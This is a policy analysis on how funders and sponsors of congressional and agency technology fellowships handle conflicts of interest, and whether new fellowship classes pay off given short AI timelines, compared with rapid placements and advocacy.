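The sponsor's introductions affect which offices get fellows. If the sponsor's staff first mention a class of fellows to the offices they know best, a funder's allies in Congress may get first choice without asking for it.

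A fellow who has an hour to answer a technical question will phone someone they already know, often through the sponsor. Jason Matheny of RAND, who recommended to Congress in 2023 that AI developers be licensed, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. A fellow who called him about licensing would have got a well-informed answer from someone with a firm view, and the host would have seen the fellow's memo without knowing about the call.

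Fellows also have to think about their next job. Many who cannot stay in government will look to think tanks, some of which depend on the same foundations as the sponsor. A fellow with three months left may soften a memo that would annoy a possible employer. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot about fellows who had come from AI companies, he replied that some former employees are quite critical of those companies. That is a fair answer about past employers, but people are usually more careful about one they hope to join.

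### Refusing company money

TechCongress says on its *About Us* page that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations. fundsforNGOs, a website for grant-seekers, reported in June 2026 that Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding.

This rule prevents a company from paying for the person who helps regulate it. It also removes the company's power to threaten the sponsor's budget. It does not cover people who made their money at a company, still own shares in one, or advise one. For example, it would have allowed Craig Mundie's personal gift to the 2023 AAAS group, although he was advising Microsoft and OpenAI at the time.

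Companies can also work with a sponsor without paying it. Horizon's newsletter article *The “AI for Science” opportunity* discloses that Horizon belongs to Accelerate Science Now, a network of companies and think tanks that supports a bipartisan Senate project on science and AI. Membership is a much weaker tie than a grant, but it is still awkward for an organisation that says it does not take or advance particular policy positions.

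A ban on company money can reduce the number of fellows a sponsor places. Without such money in 2023, AAAS would have had to find another donor or send the Senate about four AI fellows instead of six.

### Capping each funder's share

TechCongress says that no single funder provides more than 25 percent of its budget. An undated profile on the job board Diversify Tech has nearly the same text but puts the limit at 20 percent. TechCongress's own page is the better source, and it has been updated since January 2025, because it names John Thune as Senate majority leader. TechCongress may have raised the limit at some point.

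The difference between a 20 percent and a 25 percent cap matters when a large grant arrives. If the Knight Foundation paid its $2.5 million evenly over five years, or $500,000 a year, TechCongress would need an annual budget of at least $2 million to stay within a 25 percent cap, or $2.5 million to stay within a 20 percent cap.

A cap on the share of a sponsor's money that can come from any one donor makes it possible to refuse a funder. A sponsor with fifteen fellows that loses a quarter of its money might have to cut four places, while one that loses its only large donor may have to close. Staff at a sponsor with a cap will therefore feel less pressure to choose fellows or speakers a donor would like. But under a 25 percent cap, four foundations with the same opinions can still provide all the money, and the cap doesn't affect whom fellows call or where they want to work.

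A cap can also fail when money passes through other organisations. Horizon put $150,000 towards the 2023 AAAS group, and much of Horizon's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Under a cap that applied only to immediate donors, the $150,000 would have counted as Horizon's. TechCongress's published rule does not specify whether the original source of the money also counts. A stricter rule would combine all gifts that come from the same person, whether directly or through other organisations.

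A cap on any one donor's share of funding is hardest for a new sponsor to meet. To accept the whole $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, under a 25 percent cap, Horizon would have needed another $35.5 million from other donors. Hardly any new organisation could raise that much. A more realistic rule would let a new sponsor rely on one funder for its first two or three years, then lower the limit each year on a published schedule.

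### Publishing funders and placements

Disclosure lets hosts, reporters and rival groups look for a funder's routes to influence, but it does not close any of them. It works only if it identifies the original donor. Grantable, which compiles grants from US tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024.

| Source of Horizon's recorded grants, 2022–2024 | Amount | Share |
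|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable | $17.4 million | 58% |
| Six other funders | $0.8 million | 3% |

The three organisations in the middle row pass on other people's money, and the filings do not name the donors. In 2024 the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable supplied about 95 percent of the recorded total. The donors could be dozens of unconnected families or one couple. A sponsor usually knows who they are, and could publish their names or at least say how many there were and whether any had a stake in AI.

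The filings also appear late and are hard to reconcile. The newest grants on Grantable's list are from 2024. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, lists Horizon's total revenue for 2023 as $4.4 million, but Grantable lists the $11.8 million from Good Ventures under the same year, probably because donor and recipient recorded the grant in different years. An outsider therefore cannot reliably work out any funder's share of Horizon's budget in a given year.

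Funders can fill some of the gaps. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 for TechCongress over 36 months from 2023, about $150,000 a year, and the same amount over 40 months from 2026, about $135,000 a year.

Publishing placements is just as important, because a list of donors is of little use to readers who don't know which offices the money reached. Even a full list of placements would not show what a fellow wrote. AAAS asks fellows to credit legislation to the legislators, and to say "I helped write this bill" instead of "I wrote this bill". This practice is normal in Congress and usually more accurate, but it leaves little record of what the fellow contributed. The host could keep a private list of each fellow's main drafts and who reviewed them.

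Some donors will give less if their names become public, and named fellows may face attacks over money they did not help raise. A sponsor can reduce the risk to fellows by publishing each fellow's office and subject without a photograph or long biography.

### Keeping funders out of selection

TechCongress says its funders have no influence over selection, training or the choice of offices. This is the broadest limit that any of the three sponsors publishes, covering three of the five routes of influence. TechCongress also says it avoids candidates with narrow interests, policy objectives or agendas. That may keep out activists for a funder's cause, but it would also keep out activists for unpopular causes and perhaps some excellent specialists.

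Horizon has a different rule. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that its fundraising policy requires it to work independently of donors, and that it refuses money from anyone who seems to want to influence a specific policy outcome. This excludes a donor who asks for a licensing law, but not one who expects informed fellows to favour licensing and doesn't say so.

Some scientific societies cannot have such a barrier because they fund the fellows they select. AGU's *Review Process* explains that the American Geophysical Union selects, sponsors and supports its own congressional fellows, although AAAS coordinates the wider programme. A committee of former fellows and members with policy experience chooses them. The committee's experience should help it choose well, but nobody independent of the society decides who gets its money.

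Even a strict barrier cannot stop staff from guessing what a funder wants, especially when a grant is due for renewal. General-support grants, which the sponsor can spend as it likes, reduce this pressure because the funder has not paid for a particular kind of fellow. Examples include the Packard grants to TechCongress, money from the Hewlett Foundation, and the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon. The drawbacks of a barrier are comparatively minor. The main one is that the sponsor loses the funder's knowledge of the field, which it can replace by asking several outside experts to score applications.

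### Letting the host direct the work

Horizon's host organisations fully supervise and direct fellows' work, according to Opportunity Desk's (2026) copy of the 2027 call. In *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026), AAAS asks each office to name someone who tracks the fellow's assignments, oversees progress and gives feedback. Fellows must agree on a written plan within 45 days of starting, according to AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff*.

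These arrangements prevent a sponsor from assigning work to suit a donor. They do little to limit the influence of people the fellow calls for advice, and nothing to limit the influence of an employer the fellow hopes to join. Offices often want a fellow because they lack technical knowledge, so the supervisor may not notice that a first draft is slanted.

Some sponsors keep a say in the fellow's duties. The National Academies require their programme officer to approve any major change in them. This protects fellows who joined to work on science policy from being given clerical work, but it also lets the sponsor veto the host's plans for them. A better rule would let the sponsor object only when the new work has little educational value. The same terms ask fellows to meet their mentor at least once a month, which is too seldom for someone drafting a contested bill.

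Close supervision takes a senior aide perhaps an hour or two a week. That is a real burden in a small personal office, but the supervision also makes the fellow more useful.

### Recusal and later jobs

Under a recusal rule, a fellow steps aside from work that affects a funder. Of the safeguards discussed here, only recusal removes the fellow's influence over a particular decision, whichever of the routes described earlier might have biased them. However, the host loses the fellow's help whenever the subject comes up. The rule must also specify how directly the work must affect the funder, and whether it covers the sponsor's other donors.

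AAAS requires fellows to follow both its own conflict-of-interest policies and their host's. In *Step 7* of its application form for 2023, AAAS told fellows to disclose activities, jobs and financial interests that could bias their work or appear to. Disclosing a conflict did not disqualify a candidate. These rules are sensible for a fellow's own shareholdings, but they do not clearly cover a fellow whose sponsor depends on a funder who owns shares.

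A rule could bar fellows from joining an affected company, or a group that depends on the sponsor's main funder, for a year after the fellowship. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But it would do the most harm to fellows who wanted to stay in government and could not find a post, it would discourage the experienced engineers whom offices most need, and it would be difficult to enforce once fellows were no longer being paid. A rule with fewer drawbacks would require fellows to tell their supervisor as soon as they start talking to a possible employer, and to leave work involving that employer to colleagues until the talks end.

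### What the three sponsors publish

In this table, "undisclosed" means that the sponsor does not appear to publish a rule, though it may apply one privately.

| Safeguard | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company money | Refused | Refused, according to fundsforNGOs | Accepted for the 2023 AI fellows |
| Cap on one funder | 25% of the budget | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Original donors and amounts | No full list with amounts; some funders publish their grants | Largely undisclosed | Companies named for the 2023 AI fellows, with their combined share |
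| Placements | Names and offices published | Fellows named and profiled | Public directory of alumni |
| Barrier around selection | Covers selection, training and offices | Independence from donors; details undisclosed | Companies had no say over the 2023 AI fellows; some societies choose the fellows they fund |
| Host control | No detailed rule beyond those of Congress | Host fully directs the work | Host mentor and written plan |
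| Recusal over a funder's interests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | General conflict policies; treatment of funders undisclosed |
| Limit on later jobs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

TechCongress has the strongest published rules on money, and AAAS the most detailed on supervision. Horizon relies mostly on control by the host office and its own independence, so it has the most to gain from publishing its fundraising policy in full. None of the three has published a clear rule for fellows whose work affects one of the sponsor's donors.

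### A fellow asked to draft a licensing provision

Suppose a foundation pays a fellow's salary through a sponsor, and the foundation's main donor owns shares in a leading AI company. The fellow is the only technical person in a senator's personal office. The senator wants to require licences for powerful AI models, and the office's legislative director asks the fellow to draft the clause that defines who needs one.

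The clause might depend on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. If the donor's company and two others use more than 10²⁷ operations, and four smaller rivals use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover all seven, while 10²⁷ would cover only the largest three. The lower threshold might help the donor's company by burdening its rivals, but the company might also oppose licences altogether. A fellow could make a respectable technical argument for either threshold.

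If disclosure is the only rule, the fellow tells the director about the donor's shares and then writes the clause. The office keeps all of the fellow's knowledge, and the explanation takes perhaps an hour. But the director knows that the number in the clause may be slanted and can't tell whether it is. Disclosure would work much better on a committee with a second specialist.

Under recusal, the fellow does not work on the clause, so nobody has to determine which way the donor's shares might bias the advice. The director still needs a number. The Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office or the committee's staff may help, but an office in a hurry is likely to listen to whoever calls back first, which could easily be a lobbyist for one of the seven companies. If the lobbyist worked for the donor's company, the office would have replaced an adviser remotely connected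 to that company with one the company pays.

Recusal from licensing can also extend to safety testing, incident reporting and chip exports, because these topics overlap with it. A fellow who must avoid all of them has little AI work left. An early-career TechCongress fellowship lasts ten months, so a fellow who stepped aside for two months would lose a fifth of it.

If the office relies on supervision, the fellow drafts the clause and the director reviews it. This lets the office use the fellow's expertise while leaving the decision to someone the foundation does not pay. But if the draft contains only one threshold, the director may mistake it for a technical fact. The director should ask for both thresholds, the companies each would cover, and the best argument against the one the fellow prefers.

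This kind of supervision is the best of the three for this office, provided that the fellow also discloses the donor's shares and an outsider checks the draft. The fellow can explain how to measure computing power and what safety tests can detect. An academic with no ties to the foundation or the seven companies then spends an afternoon reviewing the options before the director chooses the threshold and any exemptions. If the office cannot find such an academic in time, a draft from the fellow, with the donor's shares disclosed, is probably safer than one from a lobbyist.

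Full recusal makes sense when the fellow owns shares in an affected company or is discussing a job there, or when the provision would plainly single out the donor's company. The Senate's conflict rules may also require it. Those rules can cover a programme's funders, so the office should give the facts to the Ethics Committee before the fellow writes anything.

### What a host office should ask

The office should put these questions to the sponsor before it makes an offer:

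- Who were your five largest original donors last year, and what share of your budget did each provide?
- Do any of them own part of an AI company, run one, or campaign on a subject our office handles?
- Did any funder pay for this particular fellow, this subject or a placement with us?
- Who selected the fellow, and who spoke at the training?
- Can you end the placement or veto a change in the fellow's duties, and for what reasons?
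- What do you tell your funders about our office's work?

Reports to funders are easy to overlook. AAAS, for example, sends host agencies or other funders an annual report on the fellowship year. Such a report may be harmless, but a congressional office will not want it to include the office's unpublished plans.

The fellow can answer other questions:

- Which shares, unpaid posts and recent employers could affect your work here?
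- Do you have a job to return to, or are you talking to anyone about the next one?
- Whom would you call about a hard question on AI, and who would disagree with them?

The office then has to decide who else can check the fellow's technical work and which subjects the fellow will not work on. If nobody else in the office can check the work, the office should find an outside reviewer before the fellow starts, while there is still time to find one without ties to the sponsor. It should also keep the sponsor's answers in writing, because a reporter may ask about the fellow two years later, when both the fellow and the supervisor have left.

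## Deciding whether fellowships pay off in time

A funder with short timelines can admire technology fellowships and still refuse to pay for another class. The argument for refusing is that fellows gain influence as they become more senior, which takes years, that governments may make their most important decisions about AI before then, and that the same money could buy work that has an effect sooner.

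### Whether influence has to wait for seniority

Crosson and colleagues found that long-serving aides help committee chairs pass laws. A fellow who arrives in Congress in 2027 cannot become a long-serving aide by 2030.

Other kinds of influence come sooner. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, even people in fairly junior government jobs can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to staff who know the subject. The charity wants readers to consider these careers, but its claim fits what supervisors told Shorr, which was that their fellows were doing real work within two months.

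A fellow can also gain influence because the host does. In 2023 Bordelon reported that TechCongress had a fellow working on AI policy for Senator John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican. Thune became majority leader in January 2025. A fellow who stayed on in his office would have been working for the majority leader after about a year, without a promotion.

Congress promotes people faster than the civil service does. The average House aide leaves after just over two years, so an aide with three years' experience already knows the House better than most colleagues. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes so long. A sponsor can avoid the wait by recruiting people who are already senior, as Horizon has begun to do.

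The first two premises therefore matter mainly for young fellows who hope to run an agency office or a committee staff one day, and much less for fellows whose job is to catch technical mistakes this week.

### How soon governments will decide

The government has already made some important decisions about AI. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump asked AI developers that month to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review. About two weeks later, his administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models from the public everywhere. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

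During the dispute, White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. A technically trained adviser could have told the officials that in a few minutes, although they may have had such an adviser and ignored the advice. The dispute lasted about two weeks, so only people already in government could have helped. Someone who read about the dispute and applied to the next Horizon class would start work a year later.

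Legislation moves more slowly. In June the main federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was still a discussion draft. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, and would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In September, LaCasse (2026) found that lawmakers in both parties were still floating proposals, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

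Work on a law also has to start well before the law is needed. If Congress takes nine months to pass a popular bill, and an agency takes another fifteen to hire staff, write the rules and bring them into force, the process takes two years. On that schedule, work on a bill meant to bind companies by March 2028 should have started by March 2026, while work on one meant to bind them by June 2030 can start as late as June 2028.

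A funder who expects the decisive moment in early 2028 should therefore give little weight to new laws and much more to export rules, testing agreements and executive orders. That is a reason to place fellows in agencies rather than Congress. If the funder expects it in 2030 instead, there is still reason to place fellows in Congress, because the class of 2027 could help write the law.

People have misjudged these deadlines before. In 2023 Craig Mundie called the interest in AI legislation a "once in a hundred years phenomenon" and thought AAAS's next regular class of fellows would miss it. The main questions were still open in June 2026, so those fellows would have arrived in time to work on them. Congress can take so long to act that advisers who arrive late can still help, but they would be too late for an agency dispute that lasts two weeks.

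### Counting useful months

A rough calculation shows how much the cutoff matters. Applications for the Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2027 class closed in August 2026, and fellows typically start the following summer, according to a calendar reproduced by Binghamton University. Suppose the class has 35 fellows, the number Horizon expected to train and place in 2026. Suppose also that they start at the beginning of July 2027, need two months to become useful, and leave at the end of June 2028.

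If the important decisions are over by the start of March 2028, each of the 35 fellows will have had six useful months, from September to February, for a total of 210 fellow-months. With a cutoff at the end of June 2030, each fellow gets all ten useful months, for a total of 350. If 27 percent then stay in government, which is the share of TechCongress fellows who have stayed in Congress, 9.45 people work for another 24 months and add about 227 fellow-months, bringing the total to about 577.

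The next table varies one assumption at a time. It adds a cutoff at the end of 2028.

| Assumption changed | Start of March 2028 | End of December 2028 | End of June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 407 | 577 |
| Fellows need four months to become useful | 140 | 337 | 507 |
| Everyone starts and finishes three months late | 105 | 378 | 548 |
| Only 10% stay in government | 210 | 371 | 434 |
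| Half the class works at think tanks, which count for nothing | 105 | 203 | 288 |
| Half the class serves a second year | 210 | 483 | 730 |
| The class starts in July 2028 instead of July 2027 | 0 | 140 | 463 |

The last row matters most to a new donor. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026, so a donor who decides in December is probably too late to enlarge that class. The money would instead pay for people who apply in August 2027 and become useful in September 2028, which is too late to contribute anything if the cutoff is March 2028.

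At $200,000 per fellow, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's average in 2022, the class of 2027 would cost $7 million. That is about $33,000 per useful month with the March 2028 cutoff and $12,000 with the June 2030 one. Fellowships would still have some value on the shorter timeline, but each useful month would cost nearly three times as much.

Two things would lower these totals. Some of the fellows who stay would have entered government anyway, as many finalists did in the study by Linos and colleagues. Fellows also work on subjects other than AI, and only nine of TechCongress's fifteen job descriptions for 2026 mention it. If 60 percent of the work concerned AI, the 210 months would fall to 126. A funder cannot easily raise that share through TechCongress, whose founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that applicants who only want to work on AI are a "red flag".

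The calculation also treats every month as equally valuable. A fellow at the Commerce Department in June 2026 could have done more good in two weeks than in the rest of the year. Nobody can schedule such periods, so sponsors can best prepare by placing fellows in several agencies at once.

### What the forecasts measure

The March 2028 cutoff matches the target OpenAI set itself in *Research acceleration* (2026) for building an automated AI researcher. The company said it had already built a research "intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target is not a forecast, and it concerns research at only one company. Congress could still pass laws after OpenAI met it, but the worry is that AI would then improve faster than anyone could write rules for it.

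Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that this figure probably reflected the views of many people in the AI companies. He added that some forecasters with good records saw about a 10 percent chance of this happening in 2026. Todd was reporting conversations rather than a survey. People inside the companies know best how much their tools help them, but they may also overrate their own products.

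The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) estimates that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. If that pace held, the tasks would become 30 to 45 times as long in the 22 months between the August 2026 deadline and the end of the class of 2027's first year. A fellow's knowledge of particular models would be badly out of date by then, so sponsors should probably select for the ability to keep learning.

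The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date, but for a harder milestone. It reports experts' forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI arriving by then, so the date by which they think it is more likely than not to arrive is presumably later than 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

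OpenAI could therefore meet its target in 2028 even if the institute's experts are right about 2050. A funder can't work out from any of these dates when a technically trained person in government will stop making a difference. That could happen before AI automates research, if the armed forces come to depend so heavily on one company that legislators no longer dare to regulate it. It could also happen long afterwards, because governments often write their strictest rules after something has gone wrong.

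### Which replies justify another class

Defenders of fellowships can point to alumni already in government. Horizon lists some at the Department of War, the State Department and a national commission on biotechnology. They can act this month, which is a good return on money donors spent several years ago, but new donations can't produce more alumni in time for 2027. This argument therefore supports funding people who already have experience, for example by paying for second terms, but gives almost no support for funding a new class.

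A second-year fellow needs no time to learn the job. Most of Horizon's class of 2026 started that summer, so a second year would run from about July 2027 and provide eight useful months before March 2028. At $200,000 for the year, each useful month would cost $25,000, compared with $33,000 for a newcomer in the class of 2027. The newcomer might be better, but the host already knows how good the second-year fellow is.

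Defenders also say that fellows help within months, without needing senior jobs. Shorr's interviews support this claim, as does Horizon's history, since its fellows were working for the senators who led on AI legislation less than two years after Open Philanthropy's first grant. The argument justifies a new class if the funder expects important decisions after September 2028, when that class would become useful. If the funder expects the important decisions before then, the argument supports classes that have already started or are about to.

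New classes of fellows are easier to justify for carrying out rules. 80,000 Hours argues that carrying out policies is often a bigger bottleneck than devising good ones, and gives the opioid crisis as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising until 2022, largely because illegal fentanyl had replaced prescription drugs as the main threat. AI may well change faster than the drug trade did.

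Plenty of this work is coming. The June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing advanced models, and someone will have to update the tests as the models change. If Congress passed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in late 2027, the rules might take effect in early 2029, as a class that started in July 2028 was settling in. The responsible agency would need people who could read two audits a year from each large developer and notice what an auditor had left out.

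AI may do much of the audit reading by 2029, and a funder with very short timelines might expect it to do all of it. But the agency would still need someone who could tell when the model was wrong, because it would be unwise to rely on a company's model for the final judgment on that company's audit.

Finally, forecasts are uncertain. Todd describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest one, because a new graduate and a senior official have different opportunities. *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2025 career guide, advises readers to enter the field, learn how policy works, and later move into jobs with more direct impact. That advice is sensible for someone who has ten years to follow it. Uncertainty justifies some spending on new classes of fellows, along with some spending to prepare for the possibility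 that 2028 is already too late for those classes to help.

### Faster ways to get people into government

Horizon has responded to the time problem with its AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people. The main track pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and the senior track starts at $250,000, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026). Horizon prefers applicants who hold or have held a security clearance, because several of the offices require one.

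Suppose a donor gives $7 million for a second round of this fellowship. At a total cost of $250,000 each, that pays for 28 fellows. If they start in April 2027, need one month to settle in and stay for a year, they will provide 280 useful months by March 2028. For the same money, the ordinary class of 2027 would provide 210 by then, and the class of 2028 would provide none.

Clearances could undo this advantage, since 80,000 Hours warns that they can take many months. If they delayed everyone until October, the 28 people would each have four useful months before the cutoff, or 112 in total. The faster programme is also less impressive with a cutoff of June 2030. It would provide 308 months during the fellowship, and up to 512 if 27 percent stayed in government, compared with 463 for the ordinary class of 2028. Experienced people may be less likely to stay, and some of them would have returned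 to government without Horizon's help. Horizon does not appear to have published how many people the first round placed, or how quickly.

AAAS showed in 2023 that a sponsor can move fast. It went from an idea to six AI fellows at work in roughly two months, while Horizon's ordinary class takes most of a year. But AAAS already ran a large fellowship programme, and Mundie knew people who could pay, advantages that a new sponsor would lack. The hurry may have made it harder for AAAS to turn down money from AI companies. A sponsor could avoid that problem by raising a reserve from acceptable donors in advance.

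A sponsor could also keep a reserve of candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that 3,700 people applied for a fellowship in which participants develop AI safety policies. Most of them probably lack the experience for a rapid placement, but there is evidently enough interest. The sponsor could ask finalists who narrowly missed a place whether they would take a government job at a few weeks' notice, since it has already interviewed them and checked their references.

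Horizon's Career Accelerator is cheaper and less certain. It runs from September 2026 to May 2027 and introduces participants to people who are hiring, but does not place them in jobs. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, participants can also request up to $100,000, for example to support themselves in an unpaid policy job.

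A participant who started a government job in January 2027 and needed two months to learn it would have twelve useful months before March 2028, twice as many as a fellow in the class of 2027. If every participant received the full $100,000, half the cost of a fellow, one in four would have to find such a job for the programme to match the fellowship's useful months per dollar. That share is not implausibly high, but the only public evidence is a few testimonials, and the programme also helps people into think tanks and graduate school, which would not count towards it.

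Horizon also runs a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation. Harvard's *AI Innovation &amp; Security Policy Workshop* reproduces an announcement that the workshop had 42 attendees in 2025. Some of them now work at, or are affiliated with, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. The announcement does not give their number, and people who travel to Washington for a policy workshop are often already on their way into policy. Still, three days of hotels and flights cost so little that the workshop would be worthwhile if it moved even one or two good people into government a year early.

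### Briefings and advocacy

Funders can also pay people to persuade the government from outside. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, has the best-documented recent results. By May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed its statement, which recognises the risk of human extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, credits these signatures to about three full-time staff working over sixteen months.

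Members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found wrote the evaluation. They disclose this connection, and signatures are at least easy to check. The timing is less clear, because ControlAI's own policy adviser dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the evaluation does. Three people working for twenty months is 60 staff-months, so they gained about two signatures per staff-month, which is still fast.

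*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes the campaign's first few supporters as the hardest to win. Growth was then steady until the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, after which they began introducing colleagues. The success rate also rose. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the legislators García Martínez met had backed the campaign. A year later, nearly half of those who had not already supported it were signing after a meeting. A new campaign in another legislature would have to go through the same slow start, just as a new fellow has to learn the job.

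The signatures have not yet produced a law. They led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven members of Parliament co-sponsored the amendment, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared. Thirty-two of the 125 signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and most of the rest are backbenchers. Over about fifteen months, ministers, who decide most of what Parliament votes on, had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI.

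In about nine months, ControlAI's US team, equivalent to 1.2 full-time staff, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. That took about eleven staff-months, close to the useful time a fellow gives one office in a year. By March 2026, the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*).

At 45 minutes each, the length of ControlAI's British briefings, 90 of these meetings take less than 70 hours, while a fellow spends about 1,700 hours in an office in ten months. One British legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A briefer can suggest something before leaving, but a fellow is still there to write the letter, find a co-sponsor and deal with the objections that come up the following week.

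ControlAI also seeks a particular outcome, whereas a fellow is supposed to help the office decide. It withholds its support from measures, such as a moratorium on data centres, that would not reduce the risk of extinction. A briefing is the quicker way to get the attention of a legislator who has never thought about advanced AI, but a fellow is far more useful to one who already wants to act and doesn't know how.

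In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that the ratio should be reversed, because good policy ideas do not spread or become law unless people push for them. He was raising money for his own advocacy group at the time. He mainly criticized research that nobody in government reads, and placed fellows are neither researchers nor advocates, so his ratio has little direct bearing on them.

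Part of his argument does apply to them. By his count, which García Martínez quotes, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. If a bill is failing because these companies oppose it, another engineer in a senator's office will not get it passed. But he also recalled meeting with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which one competent fellow could have told them.

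Advocacy may not change the law any faster. The evaluation of ControlAI compares it with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which won the world's first binding national climate law. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, and most members of Parliament signed a motion in support, but the law still took three and a half years. A campaign that began in January 2027 and went equally well would succeed in mid-2030. Campaigns can win public statements much sooner, and those may be enough to make a minister or an agency act.

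Donors also can't always move money between fellowships and lobbying. American private foundations generally cannot earmark grants for lobbying, so a foundation may be able to fund fellows and general education but not a campaign to pass a particular bill. Individual donors have more freedom, but one who funded both a campaign to ban superintelligence and the fellow advising a senator on it would give critics much better evidence than they had in 2023. A donor who wants to fund both should tell the host office or leave one to another donor.

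### Dividing a budget

A funder should start by estimating the chance that the important decisions will be over by the end of 2028, when the next ordinary class would have had only four useful months. That chance is usually lower than the chance that AI will have automated AI research by then. Someone who accepts Clark's 60 percent for automated AI research, but thinks government would still matter in half of those cases, should use about 30 percent.

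The first fifth of the budget can go to people who are already in government, through second terms for good fellows and short grants that keep others in Washington while they wait for a permanent job. This is worth doing under any forecast. The funder can then multiply the rest by the chance of an early cutoff, spend that amount on faster work, and put what remains into the next ordinary class. For a budget of $10 million, with each ordinary fellow costing $200,000, the division looks like this:

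| Chance that the decisions are over by the end of 2028 | Current fellows and alumni | Faster work | Next ordinary class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $0.8 million | $7.2 million (36 fellows) |
| 30% | $2 million | $2.4 million | $5.6 million (28 fellows) |
| 60% | $2 million | $4.8 million | $3.2 million (16 fellows) |
| 90% | $2 million | $7.2 million | $0.8 million (4 fellows) |

This is a rule of thumb. A funder who was sure which option bought the most useful months might want to put everything into it, but each option gets worse as it grows. Only so many experienced people with clearances are willing to move to Washington in the spring, and a briefing team eventually runs out of new offices to brief. In the bottom row, four fellows are too few to justify a separate class, so the money should go to a sponsor that already runs one.

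The funder should spend the money meant for faster results on whatever is holding up policy. If officials want to act but lack expertise, as they seemed to in June 2026, the funder should pay for rapid placements in agencies. If legislators have the power to act but no interest in using it, the funder should pay for briefings first, or for advocacy if they already know the arguments and are giving in to pressure.

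The funder does not have to commit the money in the last column yet. Horizon's next call will probably open in the summer of 2027, so the sponsor needs a promise by about May. By then the new Congress will have shown whether it can move an AI bill, and OpenAI will be less than a year from its deadline. But the money for rapid-response fellows has to go out in January, because a group of 28 would have 280 useful fellow-months before March 2028 and would lose 28 of them with each month of delay.
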